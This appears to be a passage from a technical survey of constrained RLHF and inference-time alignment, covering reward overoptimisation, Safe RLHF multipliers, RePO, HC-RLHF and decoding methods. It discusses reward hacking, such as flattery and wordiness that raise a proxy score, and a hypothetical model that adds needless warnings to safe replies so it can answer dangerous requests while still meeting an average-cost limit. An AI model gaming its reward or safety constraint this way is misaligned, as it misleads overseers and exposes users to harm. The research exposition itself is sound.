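Gao and colleagues measured this problem in 2022, using an experimental design that became standard for studying overoptimisation. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. Finally, they optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score, which rose with the proxy score at first but later fell while the proxy score kept rising.

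For best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N complete replies, the gold score closely followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the starting policy. The coefficient $\alpha$ is the gain from the first bit of optimisation and $\beta$ is how fast that gain wears off, so quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. Gao and colleagues chose this curve from data with N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score that optimisation could reach. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early.

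The peak suggests a second use for a threshold, keeping a score from going too high. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) call the score at which further increases start to lower true quality a *proxy point*. They looked for the proxy points of two scores at once, using the language model GPT-2 to write the next line in everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. One score, METEOR, measured how closely the model's line matched the wording of the line in the transcript. The other was 1 if a classifier found the same intent in both lines, such as asking a question, and 0 if not. They used six other automatic metrics, three for word overlap and three for diversity, as a stand-in for true quality.

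When Moskovitz and colleagues trained models to maximise only one of the two scores, METEOR or intent, quality rose and then fell. They plotted quality against both scores together and fitted a surface to the points. Because the scores are correlated, the surface peaked at a different point from the one the two separate peaks had suggested. A model trained only on METEOR reaches peak quality at one particular intent score, and at another intent score quality may peak at a different METEOR score. Thresholds that allowed for the correlation gave better results than thresholds found for each score separately.

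The constrained runs used thresholds of 0.23 on METEOR and 0.48 on intent, while keeping the model as close as possible to its starting point. With both thresholds 10% lower, quality improved faster at first but levelled off sooner. With both 10% higher, final quality was also worse. An error of about 0.02 on METEOR and 0.05 on intent was therefore enough to reduce final quality. Holding each score at its threshold worked slightly better than setting a minimum, perhaps because the intent score drifted past its proxy point when it had only a minimum.

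Finding these thresholds took ten training runs of eight to ten hours each. To save time, Moskovitz and colleagues also tried adjusting the thresholds within a single run of about 20 hours, using a search method called Nelder–Mead. With two thresholds, the search keeps three candidate pairs, which form a triangle on the plot. For each pair, the model trains until it reaches both thresholds or until an eighth of the total training steps have passed, and the researchers then measure its quality. The search replaces the worst pair with a new one, usually on the opposite side of the triangle, and repeats.

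The search worked well, though it sometimes settled on a lower peak. The first triangle was set close to the untrained model's own scores because random starting points often combined levels that the model could not reach together. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that the range of reachable pairs was small, so the first triangle may already have contained a good one.

The experiment shows that setting thresholds at the peak can help when a peak exists, but it cannot show how often one exists in practice, because Moskovitz and colleagues chose their quality metric so that overoptimisation would occur, not to model human preferences. They also needed to query that metric repeatedly to find the thresholds. If human raters replaced the metric, each new threshold would require another round of ratings.

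*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows more directly why a fixed threshold may fail. It tested the constrained method on a seven-billion-parameter model, using a gold reward model to measure quality. The constraint kept the proxy score near its threshold, but the gold score continued to change. Evidently, a model can move between replies that the proxy scores equally but the gold model scores differently.

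They trace much of the problem to replies unlike any in the proxy's training data. When a reply contained only tokens that were plausible given that data, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons. When a reply contained any implausible tokens, agreement fell to 58.1%, not far above chance. Such replies became more common as training went on. This suggests watching for unfamiliar replies as well as high scores.

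In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) group overoptimisation with wordiness, flattery and invented reasoning as ways of raising a score without doing the task better. They argue that training compresses many human concerns into a "single, uncalibrated scalar", and that strong optimisation finds replies that differ in ways the scalar misses. A threshold limits how strongly the score is optimised, but it does not restore the information lost in that compression.

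Replies should reach SITAlign's threshold of −12 but should not pass a proxy point, and these requirements can conflict. If replies become acceptable at −12 but the score stops tracking harmlessness at −15, no threshold on that scorer meets both requirements, and a better scorer is needed. A minimum on the constrained score also does not limit the primary score, helpfulness, which can still rise as far as the KL penalty allows and be overoptimised. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether its approach reduces this problem.

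### What a joke detector measures

SITAlign's humour threshold of −0.5 is harder to interpret because the paper does not name its humour scorer. Several other papers that balance humour against helpfulness or harmlessness use an open classifier called *humor-no-humor*. They include *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (2024), *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025) and the work of Lee and colleagues. A threshold of −0.5 would fit a classifier of this kind, whose raw outputs can be negative, but also many other scorers.

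The classifier is a version of DistilBERT, a small language model, trained to tell jokes from other text. Its documentation gives an F1 score of 0.95, which combines the share of jokes it identifies with the share of its joke labels that are correct. The entries for training data and intended uses contain only a note that more information is needed. The training log lists 1,677 steps per pass with 16 texts per step, or roughly 26,800 texts.

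*Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* gives an accuracy of nearly 0.8 for its helpfulness and harmlessness models, which is lower than the humour classifier's F1 of 0.95. But those models had to predict which of two chatbot replies a person preferred, which is harder than spotting a joke. A high F1 on jokes also doesn't show that the classifier can find humour in laundry advice.

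If −0.5 is the log-odds from a classifier like this one, it corresponds to a 38% probability that the reply is a joke. Raising the score raises that probability but doesn't necessarily make the joke funnier. A stale pun in a familiar format could easily score higher than a dry aside that makes people laugh. This is a reason to prefer a threshold to maximisation for such a score, since "contains a joke" is a yes-or-no requirement. The result for harm is less encouraging, as harmlessness improved much less when Dai and colleagues replaced Safe RLHF's cost model with a plain safety classifier.

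Lee and colleagues say the humour score in their experiments rewards "brief, casual replies over long expository ones". Their instructions for humour similarly ask the model to be brief and casual, to ask quick clarifying questions or to add playful asides. A reply such as "Cold water and salt. Is it a cotton shirt?" could therefore score well on humour without containing a joke. Helpfulness means a thorough, professional reply with plenty of facts, so part of the conflict they measure between humour and helpfulness may be between short replies and long ones.

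*Beyond Compromise* (2026) instead has a judge score humour on a written scale from 0 to 10. The judge considers whether humour suits the occasion, the joke is fresh and the punchline is well timed. It is told to penalise a lack of humour only if the user asked for some or the context invites it, so a serious reply about a drug overdose can still pass. Scores from 6 to 8 are for replies that raise a smile. This makes the meaning of a threshold of 6 clear, but whether people smile at the replies that reach it depends on how far the judge shares their sense of humour.

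## Enforcing the threshold during training

The right weight on the constrained score depends on the policy, which changes with every training update. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, adjusts the weight during training. Most later methods start from its formulation and change one part.

### A multiplier that follows the average cost

RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model writes replies, a reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more probable. Safe RLHF uses two scores, a reward $R$ for helpfulness and a cost $C$ for harmfulness, which comes from the cost model trained with safety labels. The language model learns from the combined score

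$$\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda\,C(x,y)}{1+\lambda}$$

through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy in any one update. The multiplier then moves as well:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar{C}_k - \ell)$$

Here $\bar{C}_k$ is a running average of the cost of recent replies, $\ell$ is the limit on that average, and $\alpha$ is a step size. When the average cost is above the limit, the multiplier rises and training penalises harmfulness more. When the average is below the limit, the multiplier falls and training puts more weight on helpfulness.

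In the second and third rounds of training, Dai and colleagues used a step size of 0.04. If the multiplier is 1, an average cost two points above the limit raises it to 1.08 in one update, and an average two points below lowers it to 0.92. A small multiplier changes much more slowly, because $\lambda_k$ appears on the right-hand side of the update rule. The same two-point excess raises a multiplier of 0.1 only to 0.1008. A model that has stayed well within the limit for a long time could therefore become harmful again before the multiplier grows large enough to prevent it.

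Dividing by $1+\lambda$ keeps the combined score on a steady scale but changes the role of the KL penalty. Dai and colleagues subtract half of the penalty from the reward and add half to the cost, so its strength relative to the combined score does not depend on the multiplier. In the Lagrangian with a fixed KL coefficient, the penalty becomes relatively weaker as the multiplier grows. The two penalties have the same relative strength at a multiplier of 1, but at 3 Safe RLHF's is twice as strong.

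### What the three rounds achieved

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions on 52,000 examples. They chose it partly because it gave both harmful and harmless replies to the same prompts. In each of three rounds, crowdworkers labelled new replies, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models, then trained the language model further with reinforcement learning. From the second round on, the researchers also wrote prompts to provoke harmful replies. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

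Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's replies to the evaluation prompts harmful. After the third round, the figure was 2.45%, and people and GPT-4 also rated the final model more helpful. The improvement reflects all the changes across the three rounds, including the new labels and the attack prompts, so it doesn't show that a moving multiplier works better than a fixed weight.

To test that, Dai and colleagues trained models on $R - \nu C$ with the weight $\nu$ fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each model's replies with Alpaca-7B's, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one property at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but still improved them less than Safe RLHF did.

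A comparison with one fixed weight would have shown very little, since that weight might have been a bad choice. Seven weights give an idea of the range of trade-offs that fixed weights can reach. If none of them matches Safe RLHF, a bad choice of weight is less likely to be the reason.

The sweep is still coarse, with no weights between 2 and 5, for example. The fixed-weight score also lacks the division by $1+\nu$. Unless Dai and colleagues raised the KL coefficient to compensate, a weight of 100 would have left the KL penalty with almost no effect, which could have been enough to degrade the replies. This matters less for weights of 1 and 2, which came closest. Theory suggests that the best fixed weight should do about as well as the multiplier, so the remaining gap may arise because Safe RLHF can penalise harm heavily while the model is unsafe and less heavily later, which a fixed weight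 cannot do.

### Finding the multiplier before training

Updating the multiplier during training makes training harder to keep stable and keeps changing the language model's objective. Huang and colleagues avoid both problems by finding a fixed multiplier, $\lambda^*$, from the dual function before training starts. Training on the resulting combined score takes about as much compute as training without a constraint.

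They also state the constraint differently. Instead of an absolute level, they require an improvement of at least $m$ over the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_2] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_2] \ge m$$

If the reference model averages −2 for harmlessness, a margin of 3 is the same as an absolute threshold of 1. But a reward model's arbitrary offset cancels out of the margin. Using a margin also allows a version called PECAN, which works from human comparisons without a separate reward or safety model.

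Huang and colleagues prove that simple gradient steps find $\lambda^*$ to any desired accuracy. Close to the solution, each additional digit of accuracy takes roughly the same number of steps. The proof assumes that some policy exceeds every margin and that no safety score is redundant.

The theorem applies to the multiplier and its corresponding ideal policy. It does not guarantee that a trained network will meet the margin, because the network may be unable to reach that policy. Huang and colleagues report that their calculations predicted the safety gains of trained models well, which suggests that the gap between the trained and ideal policies was small in their experiments. If a trained model does miss the margin, this method does not adjust the multiplier, whereas Safe RLHF would raise it because it keeps measuring the cost of the model's own replies.

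### Training directly on preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, removes both the reward model and the need to generate replies during training. It starts from the exponential formula for the best policy and solves it for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Every policy therefore implies a score for every reply. If we put these scores into the Bradley–Terry model, $Z(x)$ cancels because both replies answer the same prompt. The loss for a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$ is then

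$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

It contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute, so training becomes supervised learning on recorded pairs.

SafeDPO, proposed by Kim and colleagues in 2025, adds safety to this loss. *Suan* (2026) describes its data as preference pairs in which each reply is also labelled safe or unsafe. According to *BSO* (2026), if annotators preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, SafeDPO first makes the safe reply the winner. It also adds a margin to every pair with one safe and one unsafe reply, so that the model has to favour the safe reply more strongly. *BSO* describes the margin as a heuristic that does not follow from the optimisation problem.

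*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* presents SafeDPO as a way to solve Safe RLHF's constrained problem by supervised learning. However, the swap applies a fixed rule that a safe reply beats an unsafe one, however helpful the unsafe one is. It has no multiplier and no adjustable limit on average cost. According to *BSO*, pairs with two unsafe replies keep their order, so the model still learns which of two harmful answers people preferred. The rule also suits harmlessness much better than humour. In the wine stain example, it would rank the useless burgundy joke above the washing instructions.

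Some direct methods stay closer to the Lagrangian. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced C-DPO, which, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), combines DPO with gradient updates to a multiplier. Another method, SACPO, trains for helpfulness first and then for safety. In theory, this gives the same result as training on both together, because the first stage multiplies each reply's probability by $e^{r_1/\beta}$ and the second by $e^{\lambda r_2/\beta}$, which together give the policy for $r_1 + \lambda r_2$. The developer has to choose $\lambda$, the strength of the second stage, which acts as the multiplier.

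These methods use much less computation, but they train the model mainly on replies collected in advance. A model trained this way may start to write harmful replies unlike any in the data, and the loss would not reflect them.

### Why multipliers oscillate

In Safe RLHF, the policy and the multiplier change the same objective in opposite directions, and they may never converge. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a simple kind of game. In its smallest version, one player changes $x$ to increase the product $xy$, and the other changes $y$ to decrease it. The solution is $x = y = 0$. If both players move at once in steps of 0.1 times the slope, they circle the solution and get about 0.5% further from it each round. After 1,000 rounds, they are about 145 times as far away as when they started.

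Standard theory for such problems typically guarantees only that the average over all rounds approaches the solution. This is little help here, because developers deploy the last model, not an average of the earlier ones.

Li and colleagues also construct an example with one prompt and two possible replies. The first has a helpfulness score of 1 and a safety score of −0.7, and the second has scores of 0 and 0.3. Mean safety must be at least 0, so the policy can give the first reply at most 30% of the time. The reference model already gives it 30% of the time, and the right multiplier is 1. With their KL coefficient of 0.05, small errors in the multiplier have large effects. The best policy gives the first reply 76% of the time if the multiplier is 0.9, but only about 5% of the time if it is 1.1. In their simulation, ordinary updates kept oscillating.

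Their *optimistic* updates converged when applied to the same problem. An optimistic method predicts each player's next move and reacts to that prediction. The version for language models updates the multiplier using twice the current gradient minus the previous one. Roughly, if the average cost was three points above the limit and is now two points above, the multiplier moves as if it were one point above. The multiplier therefore slows down before the cost reaches the limit, which reduces overshooting.

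Li and colleagues prove that the last policy and multiplier approach the solution at a geometric rate if the policy can be any distribution. For a network, they prove convergence only to a region around the best policy that the network can represent. The size of that region depends on the errors in each update and on the smallest probability that the policy assigns to any possible reply. That probability is tiny for a reply of a hundred tokens, so the bound may be of little use for real models.

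They also trained Alpaca-7B with both ordinary and optimistic updates, using Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. The optimistic version ended with higher helpfulness and safety scores. But they deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the ordinary updates unstable. Their multiplier step was at least 12 times, and their learning rate for the language model about five times, the value used in Safe RLHF. The result is good evidence that optimistic updates tolerate poor settings, but much weaker evidence that Safe RLHF has a problem at its own settings.

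Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, treat the multiplier as an opponent that takes several steps for each step of the policy. They prove that training converges to a point where small changes no longer help if the objective is strictly curved in the opponent's variable. The ordinary Lagrangian is linear in the multiplier, so it would need an extra term to meet that condition. Their language-model experiment used a network of only 70 million parameters.

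### A fixed penalty that is large enough

Oscillation also stops if the multiplier doesn't move. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, fix a penalty weight $\Lambda$ and apply it only to the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. Leaving out the KL penalty, they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \Lambda \max\big(\mathbb{E}[C] - \ell,\; 0\big)$$

Unlike an ordinary weighted sum, this objective gives no reward for lowering the cost further once the average is within the limit. The weight therefore only has to be large enough, not exactly right. If it is greater than the Lagrange multiplier, no model that misses the threshold can achieve the best objective value.

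In the three-reply humour example, the multiplier was 1 for a threshold of 1. A one-sided penalty of 5 would still give a mean humour of exactly 1. An ordinary weight of 5 would raise the mean to 1.98 and leave almost no helpfulness.

Pandit and colleagues prove that the average cost exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ if the penalty weight $\Lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The policy with the highest reward minus penalty must do at least as well by that measure as the policy that solves the constrained problem, so its penalty cannot be larger than the additional reward it earns. If rewards run from 0 to $R_{\max}$, that additional reward is at most $R_{\max}$. With rewards of up to 10 and a tolerated excess of 0.1, the condition is $\Lambda \ge 100$. Their theorem also allows rewards as low as $-R_{\max}$, but the additional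 reward can then be twice as large, and this argument gives a penalty weight twice as large.

In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate penalty weight instead of the one in the theorem. Training may also fail to find the best policy for the penalised objective. Human evaluators preferred their model in about 60% of comparisons with existing methods, but it is unclear how much the penalty contributed, because they also replaced Safe RLHF's cost model with a classifier trained only on safety labels.

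### How safe replies can offset harmful ones

As with average humour, a limit on average cost lets very safe replies make up for harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). In their example, a model's replies to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average of −2.5 satisfies a limit of 0, but the second reply is still harmful.

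A limit on average cost allows more harmful replies when the safe replies are safer. Suppose the limit is −3, as in the later rounds of Safe RLHF, and every harmful reply has a cost of 6. Up to 10% of replies can then be harmful if each safe reply has a cost of −4, and up to 50% if each has a cost of −12.

| Cost of each safe reply | Largest share of harmful replies allowed |
|---|---|
| −4 | 10% |
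| −6 | 25% |
| −9 | 40% |
| −12 | 50% |

A model could move down this table by adding warnings to recipes and travel advice that were already safe. This would make nobody safer, but it would let the model answer dangerous questions more often and still meet the threshold.

Something similar happens in real models. When Peng and colleagues applied Safe RLHF to Llama3.2-3B, the average cost fell to −6.92, but 23% of the replies still had a cost above zero.

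Their alternative, *rectified policy optimisation* (RePO), counts every negative cost as zero before taking the average. The constraint becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C(x,y),\,0)\big] = 0$$

which holds only if the policy never gives a reply with a positive cost. In the two-prompt example, the rectified average is 2.5, so the harmful reply still counts as a violation. The penalty in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* looks similar, but it takes the average first and then removes negative values. For the same two replies, that penalty is zero.

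In each batch, RePO classes replies with a positive cost as harmful and the rest as safe. It trains the model only for helpfulness on the safe replies. On the harmful ones, it uses reward minus weighted cost, as in Safe RLHF. The weight increases by an amount proportional to the average cost, with negative costs counted as zero, so it never falls. It stops increasing when it reaches a cap.

This weight isn't a Lagrange multiplier. A rectified average can never be below zero, so no policy can satisfy the constraint strictly. Slater's condition fails, and the usual theory of Lagrange multipliers does not apply. Peng and colleagues prove that the constrained problem is equivalent to one with an unlimited penalty on positive costs. Training with a capped penalty only approximates this, and a language model always assigns harmful replies some probability.

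One experiment started with a model that already met the limit on average cost, although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint didn't make it safer, but RePO reduced the number of unsafe replies. Another experiment compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO on two starting models.

| Starting model | Method | Cost of zero or less | Judged safe by GPT-4 | Change in mean helpfulness score |
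|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44% | 24% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 91% | 51% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | 81% | 60% | −0.19 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96% | 72% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 42% | 22% | – |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 77% | 46% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 54% | 25% | +2.90 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | 91% | 69% | +0.16 |

RePO has the highest share of safe replies in every comparison, though SACPO gained more helpfulness on Llama3.2-3B. The costs in the table come from the cost model used to train RePO, which favours RePO. GPT-4's judgements are more independent and show a similar advantage over Safe RLHF. GPT-4 judged replies to a different mix of prompts, so the two safety columns are not directly comparable.

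Even so, GPT-4 rated more than a quarter of RePO's replies unsafe. Constraining every reply stops safe replies from offsetting unsafe ones, but it still relies on the cost model's scores. If that model gives a dangerous answer a negative cost, RePO treats the answer as safe and trains only for helpfulness.

### How certain is the average?

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keep the limit on the average but take account of the uncertainty in measuring it. Training sees a finite number of prompts and may produce a model that looks safer on those prompts than it is on others. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

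$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[C] + K\,\hat{\mathbb{S}}[C] \le \ell$$

The second term is the standard deviation of the costs multiplied by a factor $K$, which is larger for smaller samples and stricter confidence levels. After training, the method computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost for the prompts it set aside. It returns the model if the bound is within the limit and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

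Suppose the costs have a standard deviation of 6 and the developer accepts a 10% risk of error. The bound is 0.12 points above the measured average with 4,000 prompts set aside, and 0.77 points above it with 100. If the limit is 0, a model with a measured average of −0.5 would therefore pass with 4,000 prompts but fail with 100.

The procedure guarantees at most a 10% chance, or whatever risk the developer has chosen, of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit. This guarantee assumes that the measured average is approximately normally distributed and that future prompts resemble those in the test. Users who look for ways around the model's safeguards would break the second assumption. Because the guarantee covers only the average, low-cost replies can offset high-cost ones. A model that gives harmful replies half the time, as in the last row of the earlier cost table,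 could pass if its average cost was low enough.

HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, without Safe RLHF's safety labels, so a cost of zero has no fixed meaning. Being confident that the average cost is below zero is therefore not the same as being confident that most replies are safe.

None of the 30 trials at a risk level of 10% produced a model that exceeded the limit. If the true failure rate had been 10%, the chance of seeing no failures would have been about 4%. Every candidate passed the final test, so the pessimistic training seems to have been enough, and the trials don't show how well the test catches a bad model.

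Chittepu and colleagues also tried stricter limits, with one run at each. HC-RLHF met limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, while Safe RLHF missed the last two. In GPT-4's comparisons on 100 prompts, HC-RLHF's replies beat Safe RLHF's 55 times and lost 30 times on helpfulness, and won 46 times and lost 29 times on harmlessness.

### Comparing the whole distribution of costs

Another way to control rare, severe harms is to constrain the whole distribution of costs, not just the average. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses *first-order stochastic dominance*, which requires the new policy to be no more likely than the reference policy to exceed any given cost. Equivalently, if we sort the costs of both policies from lowest to highest, the new policy's cost must be no higher at any rank.

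Take five equally likely replies from each policy.

| Rank | Reference policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest cost) | −6 | −10 |
| 2 | −4 | −8 |
| 3 | −2 | −6 |
| 4 | 2 | −4 |
| 5 (highest cost) | 4 | 8 |

The new policy has a lower average, −4 instead of −1.2, and only one harmful reply instead of two. It still fails the dominance condition, because its worst reply is worse.

The method, called RAD, enforces dominance only approximately. It measures how much lower the new policy's cost is at each rank, counts any increase as zero, and requires the mean of these improvements to reach a set level. In the example, the improvements are 4, 4, 4, 6 and 0, with a mean of 3.6, so the new policy would pass at a level of 3 even though its highest cost is higher. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't by itself certify dominance. In this unweighted form, the condition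 is easier to meet than requiring average cost to fall by the same amount. The average here falls by only 2.8, because it includes the increase at rank 5.

RAD can correct for this by giving the highest costs more weight. If it counts only the worst fifth of replies, the new policy scores 0 and fails. The weighted versions correspond to *spectral risk measures*, which financial analysts use to emphasise large losses. A medical service might put nearly all the weight on the worst replies, while a general assistant might spread it more evenly.

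In experiments, RAD produced more harmless replies than Safe RLHF and was competitive on helpfulness. It also did better on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests from outside the training data. But the requirement is relative to the reference policy, so it is weak if that policy often gives harmful replies.

### What developers have used

Meta's Llama 2 (2023) had separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Broadly, training used the safety model for replies whose safety score fell below a cut-off, and the helpfulness model for replies above it. The HC-RLHF paper classifies this as using the safety model as a constraint, while Dai and colleagues group Llama 2 with methods whose weights need manual adjustment. Switching between models does work much like a threshold on each reply, so very safe replies cannot offset a harmful one. There is no multiplier to tune, but someone still has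 to choose the cut-off.

For GPT-5, OpenAI moved away from training models to either answer or refuse based on the user's apparent intent. The new reward, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), depends on the safety of the output. It penalises unsafe replies in proportion to their severity and rewards both direct and indirect help. If a question has both harmless and dangerous uses, the model can therefore give general information without actionable instructions.

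OpenAI reports that GPT-5 was safer than its earlier model o3 on such questions and considerably more helpful, and that its remaining failures were less severe. The two models differ in other ways too, but OpenAI also reports improvements in controlled experiments. Grading harm by severity lets training treat a vague hint as less serious than a complete recipe, which a single safe-or-unsafe cut-off cannot do. But developers must then decide how much helpfulness is worth a given amount of harm, a decision that thresholds were meant to avoid.

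## Enforcing the threshold while the model generates text

Safe RLHF and its successors train the threshold into the model's weights, so changing it requires more training. *Inference-time alignment* steers the model while it writes and leaves the weights unchanged. The same model can then serve one user who wants a humour score of at least 4 and another who wants no jokes, but every reply takes more computation.

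### Filtering complete replies

The simplest method needs only a language model and two scorers. The model writes N complete replies to a prompt. A program discards every reply with a humour score below the threshold and returns the remaining reply with the highest helpfulness score. This method requires no multiplier, and the threshold applies to each reply, so a high humour score on one reply cannot offset a low score on another.

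The method fails when none of the $N$ replies meets the threshold. If a share $p$ of the model's replies to a prompt would meet it, the probability of failure is $(1-p)^N$.

| Share of replies that pass | Chance that none of 20 passes | Replies needed for a 95% chance of at least one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 5 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

If no sampled reply meets the threshold, the program needs a fallback. It can sample more replies, lower the threshold as in Simon's rule, or return the reply that came closest. If the threshold is on harmlessness, it can also refuse. The share of replies that pass depends on the prompt, so a threshold that is easy to meet for laundry advice may be almost impossible to meet for a question about inheritance tax.

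Errors in the humour scorer can lead to a reply with no joke being selected. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 replies contain a joke and pass, and that the scorer wrongly passes 2% of the other 990, or about 20 replies. Two thirds of the replies that pass then contain no joke. Jokes tend to make replies a little less helpful, so the most helpful reply that passes is probably one of the scorer's mistakes. The same error is dangerous when the threshold is on harmlessness, because the most helpful answer to a request for a weapon is likely to be a harmful one that the scorer wrongly passed. Sampling more replies (a larger N) makes this worse because it adds more mistakes to choose from.

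Filtering can only return a reply that the model has sampled, so drawing N samples raises a reply's probability by at most a factor of N. If the model jokes about laundry once in 10,000 replies, a program that draws 20 samples will return such a joke at most once in 500 runs, on average.

### Scoring each token with a reward model

Steering every token can lead a model to text that it would seldom write unaided. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, take the $k$ tokens that the model considers most likely and give each one a score:

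$$s(v) = \mathrm{LM}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + w\, r(x, y_{<t}, v)$$

The first term is the language model's output for token $v$. The second is the reward model's score $r$ for the text so far with $v$ added, multiplied by a weight $w$. The program either picks the token with the highest total $s$ or samples one, with higher totals more likely. If the first term is a log-probability, sampling in proportion to $e^{s}$ multiplies each candidate's probability by $e^{wr}$. This is the exponential formula for the best policy, with $w$ in place of $1/\beta$ and an unfinished reply in place of a complete one. For two properties, one could replace $r$ with $r_1 + \lambda r_2$, but ARGS has no rule for choosing $\lambda$.

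Khanov and colleagues tested the method on the HH-RLHF dialogues with a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, 10 candidates and a weight of 1.5. The average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Increasing the number of candidates to 40 made little difference. Raising the weight increased the average reward up to a point and then lowered it, even though the same reward model was used to steer and score the text. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight favours short-term gains.

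That fits a basic weakness of the method. Its reward model was trained on complete replies but has to score fragments. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* compares ARGS with two attempts to fix this. PARGS trains a reward model on partial replies but gives each part the label of the whole reply, so a sound first sentence counts as harmful if the reply ends with dangerous advice. CD-Q trains a network to predict the expected final score of an unfinished reply, which is the score a token-level method needs.

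With ten candidates, the reward model has to score ten texts for every token written. Khanov and colleagues found that this took only 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding for a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. Much of the reason is probably that their reward models in that family had at most 350 million parameters. In *Merge and Guide*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put the extra computation at nearly $k$ times for $k$ candidates. That figure is a better guide when the reward model is as large as the language model.

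### Combining one model per property

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, do without a reward model while generating text. They first train a separate language model for each property. Their method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), then combines the models' predictions with fixed weights. For a humour weight of $w$, it picks the token with the highest value of

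$$\pi_1(v \mid x, y_{<t})^{1-w}\;\pi_2(v \mid x, y_{<t})^{w}$$

where $\pi_1$ is the model trained for helpfulness and $\pi_2$ the one trained for humour. Here are some invented probabilities for the first word of the wine-stain reply.

| Token | Helpful model | Humorous model | Combined at w = 0.5 | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Blot" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| "First" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
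| "Panic" | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

A plain average would pick "Blot". MOD picks "First", because multiplying penalises a token that either model considers unlikely.

The rule follows from the exponential formula. If each model is the best policy for its own score, then $\pi_1$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_1/\beta}$ and $\pi_2$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_2/\beta}$. Their weighted product is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{((1-w)r_1 + w r_2)/\beta}$, the best policy for the weighted sum. In the three-reply example, the helpful model gives the replies 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, and the humorous model 9%, 24% and 67%. Equal weights make all three equally likely, which is the best policy for a humour threshold of 1. The rule is exact for complete replies but only approximate when the model chooses one token at a time.

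MOD has no threshold for humour. A developer could get a similar result by trying different weights until average humour is high enough, because changing the weights requires no training. Shi and colleagues' derivation does include a minimum score, but it applies to the weighted sum, so extra helpfulness can make up for missing humour.

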